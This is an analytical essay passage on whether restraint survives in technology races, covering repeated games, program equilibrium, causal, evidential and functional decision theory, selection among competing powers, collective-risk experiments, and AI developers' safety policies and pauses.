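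A known end to the rivalry also undermines cooperation. If two players know they will repeat a prisoner's dilemma exactly a hundred times, both will cheat in the last round because neither can be punished afterwards. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they will cheat in that round too, and so on back to the first. The risk of collapse doesn't undermine cooperation in this way, because nobody knows when the collapse would come, but a technology that both sides expect to settle the contest in a particular year might.

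Fudenberg and Maskin note that people seem to cooperate when there are many rounds, even if the number is fixed. One explanation is that each player suspects the other might return cooperation even at a loss, so both benefit from keeping up a reputation for doing so until near the end. But if the last round brings a permanent lead, reputation stops being useful just when the temptation to defect is greatest.

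### Restraint on condition

B can make retaliation part of its policy from the start. If B promises to stay slow whatever happens, A gets 47.6 by staying slow and 57.7 by speeding up. If B instead promises to stay slow only while A does, and can react at once, speeding up gets A only 32.3. An impatient A therefore exploits the unconditional promise but stays slow under the conditional one.

A will believe the conditional promise only if B can see how fast A is going, can speed up quickly, and would rather do so than stay slow. B can restart a paused programme if it keeps its laboratories and staff. If it closes the laboratories and lets the engineers go, A may reasonably doubt that B could carry out its threat to speed up.

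Inspections must also avoid false alarms. A 1% chance each year that a false alarm sets off permanent retaliation lowers the value of mutual restraint from 47.6 to 42.7. The rules should therefore define clearly what counts as speeding up. If the evidence may be wrong, a limited punishment is better than a permanent one.

Either side may refuse inspection because it would reveal too much. In the race models, knowing a rival's capability could make the race more dangerous. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* examines devices that disclose private information only if the other side's device meets some condition. It gives examples where conditional disclosure makes an efficient agreement possible but the option to disclose unconditionally does not. A and B might use an inspectorate that receives both sides' data but releases none of it until both have accepted the same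 limits.

Conditional promises can fail even when everyone intends to keep them. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, point out that if both players in a prisoner's dilemma promise to match the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the promises. If one promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions is consistent with both promises. They give the similar example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements.

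Their solution is to make each side's commitment depend on the text of the other's commitment rather than on the resulting act. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple can each hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice and sometimes better, so both can safely do it and reach a settlement. But the flexible lawyer is also aggressive towards a spouse who has no lawyer and simply cooperates. Similarly, A could be ready to sign a reciprocal treaty and still exploit a B that restrains itself unconditionally.

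Kalai and colleagues prove that with enough such devices, two players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least its guaranteed minimum, without repeating the game. This holds even when only one side can have the prize. In their "fight-or-relinquish" game, each player gets 2 if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If they choose randomly and independently, the most they can both expect is about 3.1. If a shared coin toss decides who gives way, each can expect 5. Two states racing for a single decisive technology could in theory agree to something similar, but the loser would have to keep its word after losing the toss.

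### Strategies that can read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) formalizes the promise "I will cooperate if you will". Each player submits a computer program that chooses its move and can read the other player's program. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both players then cooperate. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects. A would get at most 32.3 instead of 47.6 by switching, and neither side gains by doing so. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium, and it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

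The arrangement is extremely brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a harmless comment to one program makes the texts differ, so the other program defects. A and B could hardly expect to write identical laws, since they have different languages and constitutions.

Later work removes the need for identical text. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) uses mathematical logic to build programs that can cooperate despite differences in their code and never cooperate with a program that defects. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a related program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof, within a set search limit, that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When two such programs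 play each other, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that both will find the proof if they can search far enough.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, offers a simpler program. With a small probability ε, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. The occasional unconditional cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. Two copies always cooperate, and a player who defects against the program meets cooperation only with probability ε. With A's payoffs, defecting becomes worthwhile only if ε exceeds 60%.

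States can't submit programs, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) suggests that the same models can represent mutually transparent institutions, as well as AI agents and commitments. B could, for example, pass a law that caps its programme and lifts the cap automatically if inspectors find that A has exceeded a published limit. A can read the law and work out what would happen if A sped up. This commitment is weaker than a submitted program, which runs as written, because B's legislature can repeal the law.

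Transparency doesn't guarantee restraint either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* notes that mutual defection is still an equilibrium when programs can read each other's code. If A's rule is to be fast whatever B does, B can do no better than to be fast too. The two sides still have to choose the better equilibrium.

### When rivals think alike

Suppose now that A and B decide at the same time, with no inspections and no later chance to retaliate. A's choice can't influence B's, but if they have similar advisers and reason in similar ways, A's choice may be evidence of what B will do. Decision theorists disagree about whether A should take that evidence into account.

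Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that an agent should try to bring about good outcomes, not merely produce evidence of them. Speeding up gains A 10.1 if B is slow and 13.0 if B is fast, and A can't affect B's speed. A causal decision theorist therefore speeds up, however alike A and B are.

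Evidential decision theory recommends the act that A would be happiest to learn it had chosen, judging by everything that act would indicate. If *p* is the chance that B chooses the same as A, the two options are worth

slow: 47.6*p* + 19.2(1 − *p*)

fast: 32.3*p* + 57.7(1 − *p*)

Staying slow is better if *p* is above about 71%. At 80%, for example, it is worth 41.9 and speeding up is worth 37.3.

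The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that *p* should be 100% for ideal reasoners. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), he argues that if reason alone settles the right move, everyone who reasons correctly will arrive at it, just as two schoolchildren on opposite sides of a country will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39. Ideal reasoners in a symmetrical dilemma therefore all cooperate or all defect. Once they see this, they should cooperate, because they all prefer universal cooperation to universal defection. Hofstadter called such players superrational.

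He tested the idea on twenty friends, each of whom chose one move to play against the other nineteen. Each would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Five of the first seven replies he describes were to defect. One friend said he had lost sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating, but had found none because his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's. Robert Axelrod, whose research showed how well cooperation does in repeated games, also defected.

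Of the 21 possible pairs among those seven people, only 11 (52%) made the same choice. Hofstadter could answer that most of them had missed the argument and that people who understood it would agree, but A needs to know how B will actually reason. Hofstadter himself complained that the United States and the Soviet Union didn't see how alike they were, and a rival that doesn't notice the similarity won't act on it.

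Little theory exists on how similar B must be to A for A to rely on correlated choice. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), philosophers have mostly argued about exact copies and have discussed other opponents only informally. B has a different government and history from A, and perhaps a different attitude to risk. It may also know less or more about the danger than A does.

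The 71% threshold also assumes that B is equally likely to match A whether A is fast or slow. If B is cautious by nature and would probably be slow even if A were fast, speeding up looks more attractive. If B has more than about a 60% chance of being slow when A is fast, A should speed up even if A's own restraint would guarantee B's.

Even a high *p* may mislead if it comes from a common cause. Suppose A and B usually slow down together because the same recessions hit both. A's slowing down would then be evidence that B was slowing too, but it wouldn't cause a recession. The standard example is a lesion that causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Evidential decision theory seems to advise people not to smoke, even though smoking is harmless in the example.

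Some defenders reply that an agent can usually detect the common cause. A can look at its own budget, and once it knows about the recession, its decision adds no further evidence about B. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines a recent version of this defence and finds that it reconciles evidential and causal decision theory only with further, questionable assumptions. If the defence worked generally, it would also remove much of the evidential reason for restraint, because A could inspect its own motives before acting and learn whatever they revealed about B.

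Functional decision theory tries to separate the two kinds of correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, counting every place where that procedure, or an accurate model of it, is running. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which must give the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other. Similarly, A should treat its choice as determining both choices if B reasons as A does, but should ignore the match between them if recessions explain it. A functional decision theorist would therefore cooperate with an exact copy of itself, as an evidential decision theorist would, but would smoke, as a causal one would.

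### When the rival has already slowed down

A's actual situation is harder, because A already knows that B has slowed down. Suppose A is also sure that B will stay slow and cannot retaliate. A then gets 57.7 by speeding up or 47.6 by holding back. Causal decision theory still recommends speeding up. Evidential decision theory now does too, because A's choice can't be evidence about something A already knows.

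Whether A knows B's choice matters here, regardless of who chose first. Hofstadter asked his friends to imagine that all the other players had posted their answers a week earlier. An evidential decision theorist could still have a reason to cooperate, because the answers would be fixed but unknown. Reading those answers before choosing would remove that reason.

One attempt to extend the evidential case relies on agents A will never meet. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that a very large universe probably contains others who reason as we do, and that if we take their values into account, this is evidence that they take ours into account. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds. A's restraint towards B might then be evidence that distant agents, whose choices A doesn't know, also hold back when they could exploit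 someone. But the argument works only for those who care about what happens in distant civilisations. A wants to keep its own options open, and nothing that happens there would add to them.

Functional decision theory can recommend restraint even though A knows B's choice, depending on why B slowed down. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a problem from Derek Parfit. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can't enforce the promise, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once he is in the city, paying gains him nothing, so a causal decision theorist would refuse. An evidential decision theorist would also refuse, since he already knows he has been rescued. The driver foresees this and would leave either of them in the desert. A functional decision theorist would pay, so he usually gets the lift.

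B is in the driver's position if it slowed down because it predicted that A would not exploit it. Suppose B slows down only when it makes that prediction, and its predictions are right 90% of the time. A's prospects then depend on its policy:

| A's policy | Value to A |
|---|---|
| Speed up whatever B does | 34.8 |
| Stay slow without finding out what B has done | 44.8 |
| Stay slow if B is slow, and speed up if B is fast | 46.1 |

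If A exploits every restrained rival, it will rarely meet one, because rivals who predict the exploitation won't restrain themselves. The conditional policy is better for A than exploitation as long as B's predictions are right more than about 62% of the time. In the desert case, almost any accuracy above 50% is enough, because the traveller values his life so much more than the fare.

The middle row of the table is a problem for evidential decision theory. If A follows that theory, it does better not knowing what B has done, because it will exploit B as soon as it finds out, and B will usually have foreseen that. A would therefore pay not to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good decision theory should never make an agent pay to avoid free information.

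If A reasons causally, it would also want to keep itself from acting on its own later reasoning. Before B makes its prediction, A would give up as much as 11 years' payoff to bind itself to the conditional policy, because doing so would cause B to slow down. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes precommitment as a way for agents to reach cooperation that causal reasoning wouldn't otherwise allow. A treaty signed before the prediction might therefore make the dispute between the theories unimportant, since they lead to different choices only if B has already slowed down and A never bound itself.

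An obvious objection is that A would be giving up 10.1 for nothing, because B has already slowed down and nothing A does can change that. Yudkowsky and Soares show how strange restraint can look with an example of two transparent boxes, one that holds $1,000 and another that can hold $1,000,000. A reliable predictor fills the second box only if it predicts that the person will leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Most people think it is rational to take both boxes, yet many of them also think the traveller should pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems have the same structure, and that people who leave the $1,000 are the ones who usually find the second box full.

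A causal decision theorist can accept all this and reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. Being the kind of agent who pays can be useful, as can looking too angry to bargain with, but that doesn't make the payment rational when the time comes. The argument from results is strongest before B decides. Afterwards, it works only if A values consistency with the policy it would have wanted, and it isn't clear why an agent that wants only options should value that.

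Functional decision theory also has an unsolved technical problem. A must imagine that its decision procedure gives a different answer from the one it actually gives. If the procedure is a fixed piece of mathematics, that is like imagining that 7 plus 5 is 13. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning exists and call this the main drawback of their proposal, though they add that people manage reasonably well without one when thinking about how others will predict them. The problem is worse for a state, because its decisions come from changing coalitions and hardly resemble the output of one procedure.

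B's predictions, on the other hand, require only ordinary evidence. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling another agent's decision procedure to judging it by its reputation. B could study how A has treated restrained rivals before, how openly A debates its policy, and whether A's leaders kept earlier promises. An accuracy of 62% seems easily achievable.

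It is harder for A to establish whether B's restraint depended on a prediction at all. If B slowed down because of an accident at home or because its voters demanded it, it would have done so whatever A's policy was, and functional decision theory recommends exploitation just as the other decision theories do. A can't find out by asking, because B has a reason to say it was counting on A's restraint even if it wasn't.

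## Whether restrained actors are outcompeted in practice

Suppose A concludes that it should leave B alone. A third power, C, may be less patient and conclude the opposite. If restraint slows growth, C will gradually acquire most of the world's resources, even though A and B each chose correctly by their own standards.

### Why shared danger doesn't punish recklessness

In an invented case, B and C each start with half the world's resources. B's resources grow by 2% a year and C's by 3%, because C skips B's safeguards. C holds 73% of the total after one century and 95% after three. Even if C began with 1% of the total, it would reach half after about 470 years.

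C's recklessness endangers B as much as C, so it gives C no disadvantage relative to B. If C's programme raises the hazard from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, the chance that anyone survives three centuries falls from 74% to 16%. In that 16% of cases, C still holds 95% of the resources.

Selection would favour caution only if reckless powers ruined themselves alone and the risk of ruin were large. Suppose C is many small powers, and 0.5% of them destroy themselves each year without harming anyone else. Their combined resources would still grow by about 2.5% a year, faster than B's. C would stop gaining on B only if the yearly losses reached about 1%.

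A one-point gap in annual growth rates takes centuries to matter, but the gap could become much wider. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If C grew by 30% a year and B by 20%, C would hold 95% of their combined resources after about 37 years. A lead can also widen when two economies follow the same accelerating path. In the paper's toy example, the economy slightly further along that path grows from about 20 times the size of the other to about 150 times.

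They expect the companies and countries most willing to sacrifice safety or ethics for growth to outcompete the rest. A country that protects its environment, for example, may fall behind one that doesn't. Blackmail may also favour the callous, because a government that values its people's lives cannot credibly threaten to release a plague that would kill many of them.

The more careful actors may lower their standards to keep up. If B does this, it survives but stops restraining itself, so an observer who looked only at which powers survived would miss the effect.

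### A future that nobody chose

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result of such pressures an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming.

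He names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or technology that makes defence much easier than attack. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)

where the second and third probabilities assume that the earlier safeguards are missing. With illustrative values of 70%, 60% and 50%, the minimum is 21%. This assumes that humanity survives long enough for competition to run its course. If there is a 20% chance that it doesn't, the figure drops to about 17%.

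The premise that competition must win without these safeguards is questionable, and Assadi himself gives some of the evidence against it. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although he thinks this makes them less competitive. Constitutions and religions have also lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive available.

But he argues that this tolerance may be temporary because it depends on two conditions. Most people now live far above subsistence, so they have a surplus to spend on things that bring no competitive advantage. Technology also changes so quickly that selection has little time to eliminate institutions poorly suited to it. If growth and invention slow, both protections could disappear. A state that plans over fifty years may be able to disregard such slow selection, but A wants to keep its options for as long as possible,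 so it cannot ignore a process that takes five hundred years.

### Copying the competitor

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their competitors do. For example, an agent that wants to fill the universe with happiness and one that wants to fill it with paperclips can gather resources in exactly the same way, and differ only in how they use them at the end.

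The assumption fails when the winning strategy conflicts with an agent's values. Carlsmith mentions agents that refuse to lie or steal, agents with frail humans to protect, and strategies that create risks only some agents will accept. B's restraint is an example of the last. B can copy C's factories, sales methods and diplomacy, but it cannot copy C's speed without creating the danger it slowed down to avoid.

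A related suggestion, which Assadi traces to Carl Shulman and Christiano, is to compete now and pursue one's values later. A group that wants a life of leisure, for example, could work as hard as its competitors until it was safe from them. But caution about a dangerous programme is needed before the programme is finished, so B could postpone its restraint only if most of the danger came after the contest.

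Carlsmith's hardest case is a "locust", an agent that values growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. A locust might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted the galaxy for anything else, even paperclips, would refuse and might fall behind. Two agents that dislike a wasteful race can agree to slow down, and Carlsmith is optimistic about many such agreements, but nobody can make one with a locust because it likes the race.

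An impatient C therefore matters less than one that wants speed for its own sake, because an impatient C may still accept a treaty backed by retaliation. A is not a locust either, because it wants to keep resources available rather than use them up. But Carlsmith points out that competition favours agents who begin to value power as an end in itself. If A's leaders started out wanting options as a means to security, they could learn from success to want growth regardless of its effect on their security.

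### Ending the contest early

An actor with a large lead may be able to stop the contest before selection has finished. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leading country might do this by securing scarce minerals, writing international rules in its favour or claiming resources in space before anyone else can reach them. It might also staff its army and bureaucracy with AI systems whose loyalty never changes, which would preserve both its values and its power.

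Early lock-in helps restraint only if a restrained power is ahead when it happens. Suppose B starts with 60% of the resources instead of half. If B grows at 2% a year and C at 3%, C needs about 42 years to catch up. At 20% and 30%, it needs about five. B can therefore hold back for a while if it starts well ahead, but it has to know roughly how long it can do so, and the acceleration that makes lock-in possible also shortens that time.

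B may not need a lead if defence is easy. Assadi notes that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's GDP but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because it has nuclear weapons and can shell Seoul. In the invented case, B's share of resources falls to 5% after three centuries, but its resources have grown about 380-fold. If C cannot use its size to coerce B, B keeps its options despite falling in rank. A power that wants future freedom of action should care more about whether others can coerce it than about its share of total resources.

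No one knows whether defence will be easy. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, and concluded that leaving locusts alone might lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith says he is surprised by how confident people are on this subject.

The remaining remedy is to constrain the competition. A world authority could forbid certain kinds of agent, or limit military growth and the settlement of space. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need much of this, but he finds it frightening, because an authority strong enough to do it could also become totalitarian or stop all learning and experiment. The drawback is especially serious for A, because a government that could reliably stop C could also stop A. A would be accepting a form of domination to avoid being outgrown.

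### When ruin leaves no winner

Another reply is that if a collapse ruins everyone, nobody is left to hold the resources. The risk of such a collapse lowers the probability that reckless powers will own the future, as Assadi's adjustment for extinction does, but it gives B no advantage over C, because B is ruined too.

The reply works better for worlds that cannot harm each other. Suppose many civilisations were isolated from one another, some facing a 0.1% yearly hazard because everyone in them was restrained and others facing 0.6% because someone was not. After three centuries, a restrained civilisation would be about four and a half times as likely to have survived. Selection between civilisations would therefore favour restraint even though selection within each one favoured recklessness, but a single planet has no selection between civilisations of this kind.

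### Games in which everyone can lose

Experiments have tested whether people will make sacrifices to avoid a shared loss. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, players could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the version of the experiment.

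At a 90% risk, five of the ten groups reached the target and the others fell just short. At 50%, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10% none did. The incentives differed between the versions. A player who paid a fair share of €20 could keep €20. If nobody paid, each player could expect to keep €4 at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. At 10%, paying therefore left the whole group worse off on average, and at 50% it made no difference on average. Only the 90% version tested whether people would act on a clear common interest, and half the groups in that version failed.

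In one variation, which comes close to the position of a restrained rival, Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues had a computer make the choices in the first three rounds, so that three players paid the maximum and three paid nothing. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports that the players who had paid nothing were left richer and went on contributing much less once they could choose. When players could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to give, however, the richer ones signalled that they would make up the difference, and far more groups succeeded.

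*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested a minimal form of communication in groups of three, seven and eleven, and found that it reversed inaction. Communication helped in these games because each player was better off contributing to the target if the others did too. It should help A and B in the same way if both are patient, but much less if either would exploit a rival it fully trusted.

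### Not knowing where the danger begins

The location of the danger matters more than its size. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) ran a game with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Students proposed a target and pledged an amount before buying, but they could break their pledges.

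When everyone knew the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the target but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, no group avoided the loss. Average purchases fell from about 151 chips to 77, although students proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more than when the target was known.

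This is because an uncertain target reduces what a player gains from buying a chip. With a known target of 150, the last chip needed saves its buyer €15. With a target somewhere between 100 and 200, an extra chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The €0.05 payment raises this to €0.20, far less than the €1 an expensive chip costs. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so the group should buy it, but no individual gains by doing so.

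The same calculation predicts that a buyer gains from an expensive chip only if the range of possible targets is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested several ranges and found that behaviour changed sharply around such a threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues report the success rates, shown below beside the value of an extra chip.

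| Chips needed | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the last one needed | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Existential danger resembles the bottom rows. Nobody can identify a speed at which development goes from safe to fatal, so if A slows down a little, the danger falls a little.

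When the danger threshold is uncertain, restraint depends on the stakes, as it does in the two-speed game. With a target between 100 and 200, an expensive chip would be worth buying if the loss were more than €95 instead of €15, and cooperation could then survive the uncertainty. No student in the experiment had that much to lose, since each began with €31. A patient A, with a thousand years' payoff at risk, may have enough at stake to restrain itself without knowing where the danger begins, but an impatient A may not.

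### Newer results

Hurlstone and colleagues ran a version of the Milinski game with 240 people in Australia. Each group of six had ten rounds to reach a target, and players in groups that missed it lost 90% of their remaining money. With a known target of $120, nine groups in ten reached it. When the target could be anywhere from $0 to $240, only three in ten raised $120.

That comparison makes the groups facing uncertainty look less cooperative than they were. Their best joint plan was to raise about $107 and accept a 56% chance of catastrophe, because raising more would have cost more than it was expected to save. They came close, raising $101 on average, while purely selfish players would have raised about $11, according to the researchers' model. Most of the groups still faced a high chance of disaster.

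The researchers also gave some groups a warning halfway through that narrowed the range. A range of $84 to $156 made little difference, and four groups in ten raised $120. With a range of $108 to $132, seven in ten did, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. Only two of those ten groups raised the $132 needed to be completely safe, which required just $22 from each player. Better forecasts would have to be very precise to sustain restraint.

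Studies in the wider literature agree that unknown thresholds reduce cooperation. A short review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports mixed findings on whether knowing the odds of each possible threshold helps cooperation.

### What students cannot show

The participants risked only an evening's earnings, not their lives, their country or anyone else's future. Larger stakes might make people more careful, but they also bring generals, shareholders and voters into the decision, and laboratory experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

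These games also don't test the selection argument. A player who contributes nothing ends up with more money, but cannot invest it, grow faster or buy out the others. Each new group starts with equal endowments or ones the experimenter chose. The results show how often people make a sacrifice, but give no evidence about what happens over many generations to those who do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of online participants played rival companies in a race, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. Each participant could see the other's last action, progress and accumulated risk. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, and a company's unsafe choices endangered only itself. The finding in the title suggests that companies take more risk when they are behind.

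If states behave in the same way, B will rarely stay slow long enough for selection to eliminate it, because its restraint will weaken as A or C pulls ahead. But an experiment with private risk may understate the problem, because a company that falls behind in a real race could risk everyone's safety as well as its own.

### AI developers

Competing AI companies have written down when they will hold back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the safeguards its models require, allows the company to relax them if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

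The clause is more cautious than a promise to match whatever rivals do, but if several companies adopted it, one reckless release could still allow all of them to lower their standards. The test of overall risk may not prevent this, because once a dangerous system is available, each further one appears to add little danger. A high background hazard makes A's own programme look less harmful in much the same way.

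Anthropic had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge in February 2026. Both companies still paused part of their work between July and September of that year, so a rival that relied only on published policy would have predicted Anthropic's behaviour badly.

The pauses are a poor test of whether restrained developers lose the race. They were partial, and both companies held back within the same few months, so neither was a lone restrained developer competing with an unrestrained one. A short pause would also have only a small effect. A rival that doubled its output every year would gain about 19% on a company that stopped completely for three months. That could matter a great deal if the leaders were nearly level and the winner took everything, but a company with a larger lead could stay ahead.

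Public appeals are weaker evidence than pauses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for restraint in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A company might publish such an appeal because it fears the technology, because it wants competitors to slow down, or both. A competitor that publicly agrees sacrifices nothing until it delays a release or gives up some computing power. If it does so and the first company then speeds up, that would be exploitation in the sense used here.

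The most likely danger to A in exploiting B is that B will stop being restrained. In the earlier example of a twenty-year dangerous phase, A needed to stay ahead for about 210 years afterwards to break even. A is unlikely to stay ahead that long against a rival that takes more risks when it falls behind.
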